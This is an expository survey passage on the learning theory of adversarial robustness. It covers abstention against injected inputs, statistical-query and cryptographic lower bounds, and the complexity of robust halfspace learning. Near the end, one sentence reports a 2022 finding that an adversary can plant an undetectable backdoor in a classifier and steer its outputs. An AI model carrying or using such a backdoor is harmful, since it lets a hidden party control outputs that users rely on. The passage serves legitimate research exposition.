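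Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found nearly free protection when the learner knows the clean distribution. It keeps all hypotheses that fit the labels so far and gives this set a score, the sum over k from 0 to d of

β^k × (probability that the set shatters k fresh clean inputs).

For each new input, the learner computes what the score would become under either label. It abstains if both scores would stay high, and otherwise predicts the label with the higher one. Each mistake then cuts the score by at least a quarter. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most

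d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

mistakes, with at most 2T/β clean abstentions on average. For d = 10, a million rounds and β = T, that is 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions.

If the clean distribution is unknown, the bounds on mistakes and abstentions are much higher. When the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the learner can choose any α from 0 up to 1, make order T^α mistakes over T rounds, and abstain on order d × T^(1−α) clean inputs. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this tradeoff for every class, up to constants. With d = 10 and a million rounds, choosing α to make the two counts equal gives about 3,200 of each, ignoring constants.

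*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) had already proved a lower bound of order √T for a class of VC dimension 1. The inputs are the nodes of an infinite tree, and the target outputs 1 exactly on the nodes of one path from the root. The proof splits a million rounds, for example, into 1,000 blocks. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 1,000 children of the last known node on the path. Only one block, chosen at random, is clean.

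A learner that labels every new child 0 meets the next node on the path in about 63% of blocks and so makes about 630 mistakes. A learner that abstains until it has found that node makes no mistakes, but abstains about 430 times in the clean block. If this second learner knew which block was clean, it could abstain freely in all the others.

An adversary that reacts to the learner is harder to handle. For linear classifiers in n dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same trade-off against such an adversary, but with extra terms of order n⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of rounds. With n = 10 and T equal to one million, these terms exceed T, so the bound is informative only for much longer streams.

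All these results assume correct labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrects parts of the 2023 analysis and gives a learner that tolerates randomly flipped labels, but this learner works only for thresholds and only when the clean distribution is known.

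## When enough data exist but no efficient algorithm can use them

Hanneke and Shaeiri bounded the number of examples that a robust learner needs, but not its computing time. A learner can get a robust classifier only if one exists, the data determine one, and an algorithm can find it efficiently. Theorists usually take "efficiently" to mean in time polynomial in n, the number of coordinates or bits. Robust risk again means corrupted-input risk.

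Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proposed that limited computing time might make trained classifiers easy to fool. They first argued that a shortage of data is a less likely cause. If the learner knows that one of M classifiers is robust, RERM over that list needs only about log(M)/ε examples. If neural networks could generate each class of images from random noise, then, up to a logarithmic factor, it would be enough to have a number of examples proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers. But with 10 million weights and 10 layers, this exceeds 100 million examples, so the argument is weak for a data set the size of CIFAR-10.

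### Averages that hide the difference

The main result concerns statistical-query learners, which never see individual examples. Such a learner submits a function with values between 0 and 1, for example "1 if the third pixel is brighter than the tenth", and receives the function's average over each class to within an error of τ. The answers to T queries can be estimated from about T/τ² real examples. Logistic regression and gradient descent fit this model, but nearest-neighbour methods do not.

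A simplified version of the construction hides the label in one direction of a 10,000-dimensional space. Along that direction, inputs labelled 0 take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled 1 take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. Values from different classes are at least 0.7 apart, so anyone who knows the direction can classify robustly. But both distributions have mean 0, variance 1 and average cube 0, like a standard Gaussian, and the inputs are Gaussian in all perpendicular directions.

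A randomly guessed direction is typically almost perpendicular to the hidden one, with a cosine of about 0.01. Along the guessed direction, the classes first differ in their average fourth power, by 2 × 0.01⁴, or 2 × 10^(−8). Detecting this difference would take on the order of 10^17 examples.

Bubeck and colleagues match many more of these averages, called moments, and hide the label in many directions so that the classes are farther apart. They also blur the values slightly. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for these directions, and each query can test only a tiny share of them. For the rest, the oracle can answer as if both classes were Gaussian noise. A learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if τ is exponentially small. With unlimited time, order n examples would be enough.

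Adding a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small positive number for the other makes ordinary learning easy. A linear classifier can determine the label from this coordinate, but an adversary with a slightly larger budget can erase this difference.

This lower bound requires no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners. Other methods can sometimes do far better. For example, Gaussian elimination learns a parity function from about n examples, while statistical-query learners need exponentially many queries. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for every efficient algorithm, but could not prove it. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that a 2023 proof obtains this type of bound from matching moments alone, without otherwise limiting how far the distributions may differ from a Gaussian.

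### Labels that require a secret key

If cryptographic assumptions hold, they give lower bounds for all efficient algorithms. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits.

Suppose inputs labelled 1 are 1,000-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator with 500-bit seeds, and inputs labelled 0 are 1,000 random bits. With unlimited time, a classifier could compare an input with the output of every seed. An adversary who flips 50 bits would fool it on fewer than one in two billion random strings, because almost all random strings are far from every output. But no efficient classifier can do much better than guessing, even without an adversary.

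Another construction, for a task that does have an efficient classifier, uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which is based on the product N of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can quickly recognize the generator's outputs. Recognizing them without the primes is hard under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which states that no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers are squares modulo N. The primes take order n bits to write down, so a learner with unlimited time can determine them from order n examples. As before, adding a bit that contains the label makes ordinary learning easy.

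Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the primes help to recognize an intact output but not a damaged one. The known robust classifier tries every way of undoing the damage, so it is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as n grows. Five flips in a 10,000-bit string already give about 8 × 10^17 possibilities.

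Their own construction has an efficient classifier that tolerates flips in one eighth of the bits. It uses a pseudorandom function F, which turns a string x into a bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without a secret key. An example with label y is made as follows:

1. Choose a random x and compute F(x). If y is 1, flip the resulting bit.
2. Encode x and this bit with an error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover both from a damaged copy.
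3. Put y in front as an extra bit.

An ordinary classifier reads the first bit, which an adversary can make useless by flipping it. A classifier with the key decodes the rest, computes F(x) and compares it with the decoded bit. A learner without the key can also decode the rest, but must then predict F on a string it has not seen. If the key has 256 bits and wrong keys predict no better than coin flips, 263 examples rule out every wrong key with probability above 99%. The data therefore determine the robust classifier, but an exhaustive search might have to try 2^256 keys. This construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

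Replacing F with a function that no efficient program can predict gives a task for which no efficient robust classifier exists. This requires no cryptographic assumption, because functions on n bits far outnumber short programs, so most functions are unpredictable in this sense. With unlimited time, a classifier could still decode the string and compute the function.

### Knowing the clean data completely

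Even a learner that knows the clean distribution exactly may be unable to classify perturbed inputs. Another task from Degwekar and colleagues uses a linear code, a set of bit strings that contains the sum (modulo 2) of any two of its members. Inputs labelled 0 are random members of the code, and inputs labelled 1 are random members with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination recovers the whole code from enough examples, so the learner can classify every clean input and generate new ones.

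The adversary flips a few randomly chosen bits. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell a noisy member of a random code from a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so an efficient algorithm cannot tell the two classes apart either.

An efficient robust classifier exists if the code's designer builds in secret checks. For instance, suppose the strings have 80,000 bits and there are 10,000 checks, each of which adds up 31 bits. Each sum is even for every member of the code, and odd if every bit is flipped. If no bit appears in more than 31 checks, then 100 flips change the results of at most 3,100 checks, and a majority of the checks still gives the right label. But the learner cannot find the checks efficiently, even when given the code.

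If the adversary can flip 10% of the bits of a suitable random code, a robust classifier still exists, but there is probably no efficient one. This relies on a stronger assumption, LPN with preprocessing, under which the problem stays hard even for an algorithm that gets a short hint about the code that may take unlimited time to prepare. Degwekar and colleagues also give versions of both tasks that use integers instead of bits and rely on a related assumption, learning with errors (LWE).

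### From a hard task back to cryptography

Conversely, suppose a task has a robust classifier, but a single efficient adversary reduces every efficiently learned classifier to nearly random guessing. The robust classifier can separate the perturbed inputs of the two classes, so their distributions are very different, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Degwekar and colleagues use a known theorem to build a one-way function from such a pair of distributions. Some of these tasks also resemble public-key encryption, since one can encrypt a bit by perturbing an example with that label and decrypt it with the robust classifier.

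Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if photographs provided a new source of cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier may also have an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. However, their theorem derives one-way functions from hardness only when a single adversary works against every learner. Real attacks usually adapt to the network they target, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against such attacks also implies one-way functions. Robust learning from photographs could therefore be hard without being useful for cryptography.

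A user may also be unable to check whether a classifier is robust. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an adversary can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, then control the classifier's output through tiny changes to the input.

### Running time for halfspaces

Halfspaces are a far more natural class. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies proper learners that must work on every distribution. Finding the best robust halfspace is intractable, so the paper relaxes the goal. For example, the output might only need to withstand 90% of the budget ρ, with a risk of at most 1.1 times the lowest in the class, plus ε.

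One algorithm for agnostic robust learning of halfspaces starts from an online learner that makes at most M mistakes when some halfspace is robustly correct on every example. In the agnostic setting, even the best halfspace may get some training examples wrong, and those examples would mislead the learner. But if the current halfspace makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best one, at least one in eleven of its errors is on an example that the best halfspace gets right. The algorithm picks one of the errors at random and passes it to the online learner. It needs to pick such an example up to about M times in a row, so it may have to restart a number of times exponential in M.

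If inputs have Euclidean length at most 1 and the budget limits the length of the perturbation, M is of order 1/ρ². If the coordinates lie between −1 and 1 and the budget limits the change to each one, M is of order log(n)/ρ². The running times are then

- 2^(O(1/ρ²)) × a polynomial in n/ε for Euclidean perturbations, and
- n^(O(1/ρ²)) × a polynomial in 1/ε for coordinate-wise perturbations.

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the leading factors are about 10^30 and 10^300, ignoring constants in the exponents. With ε = 0.01, the numbers of examples needed are only about one million and seven million, ignoring constants.

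For coordinate-wise perturbations, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can substantially reduce the exponent 1/ρ², assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, this hypothesis is that even approximate versions of the logic problem 3SAT take exponential time. The proof starts from the problem of labeling k items to satisfy certain constraints, which takes about n^k time under the hypothesis, and turns it into a learning problem with ρ of order 1/√k.

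The proof tests a labelling by adding up a halfspace's weights with random signs. Suppose k is 100 and each constraint involves four items. If the labelling satisfies the constraints, the weights combine in groups of four into 25 weights of 0.04. Otherwise, they may remain as 100 separate weights of 0.01. The sum typically has size 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so a correct labelling gives a halfspace that tolerates larger perturbations.

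The lower bound applies only if the learner must withstand almost the entire budget. The constants in the proof allow a shortfall of at most one part in 10^20, so a learner that has to withstand only 99% of the budget might be much faster. The paper also leaves open whether improper learners can be faster.

These bounds do not show that perturbations make halfspaces harder to learn. The algorithm runs faster as ρ grows, because halfspaces that withstand larger perturbations are easier to find. In the realizable setting, efficient robust learners exist for many kinds of perturbation.

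Assumptions about the inputs can also help. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an improper learner for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Its running time and sample size are n^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, about the same as the best ordinary agnostic learner's. A perturbation of length r can change its output on at most an O(r) fraction of inputs. But even ordinary agnostic learning is difficult here. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies halfspaces through the origin and attributes the difficulty to adversarially chosen label errors, with no perturbation of the inputs.

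### What a cryptographic break would change

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that, for reasonable classes, computational lower bounds against all efficient algorithms need an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Cryptographic assumptions are stronger than this, but *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) shows that NP-hardness can be enough for ordinary learning if the bound also accounts for the number of examples.

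The robust constructions depend on different assumptions, so a single advance in cryptanalysis would not overturn them all. A fast factoring algorithm, including one that needs a large quantum computer, would invalidate the proof based on the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. The construction with a pseudorandom function would survive as long as some one-way function remained secure. The LWE tasks use matrices without special algebraic structure, so an attack that exploits such structure would not necessarily break them. The statistical-query bound and the task based on an unpredictable function do not depend on cryptography.

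### Are the hard tasks too artificial?

Diakonikolas and colleagues call the cryptographic tasks artificial because they do not correspond to natural classes. In their first paper, Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question was whether hardness holds for natural distributions, and noted that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises a similar concern about ordinary learning. Under lattice-based assumptions, even improper learners cannot efficiently learn intersections of many halfspaces, but the hard distribution in the proof does not resemble images or language.

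The extra coordinate that reveals the label is fairly realistic, since photographs often contain clues, such as the background, that an adversary could remove. It is less plausible that the rest of the photograph contains the label only in encrypted form. People reliably recognize photographs despite small changes, which suggests that an efficient robust classifier exists. But people draw on evolution and years of experience, so their ability does not show that an algorithm could quickly learn such a classifier from a training set.

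Some natural classes become harder to learn with an adversary. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan for classifiers whose boundary is given by a quadratic polynomial. In the realizable setting without an adversary, a learner can find such a classifier by treating products of coordinates as new features and using linear programming. Adding an adversary makes proper learning computationally hard, even in the realizable setting. The proof does not rule out an efficient improper learner.
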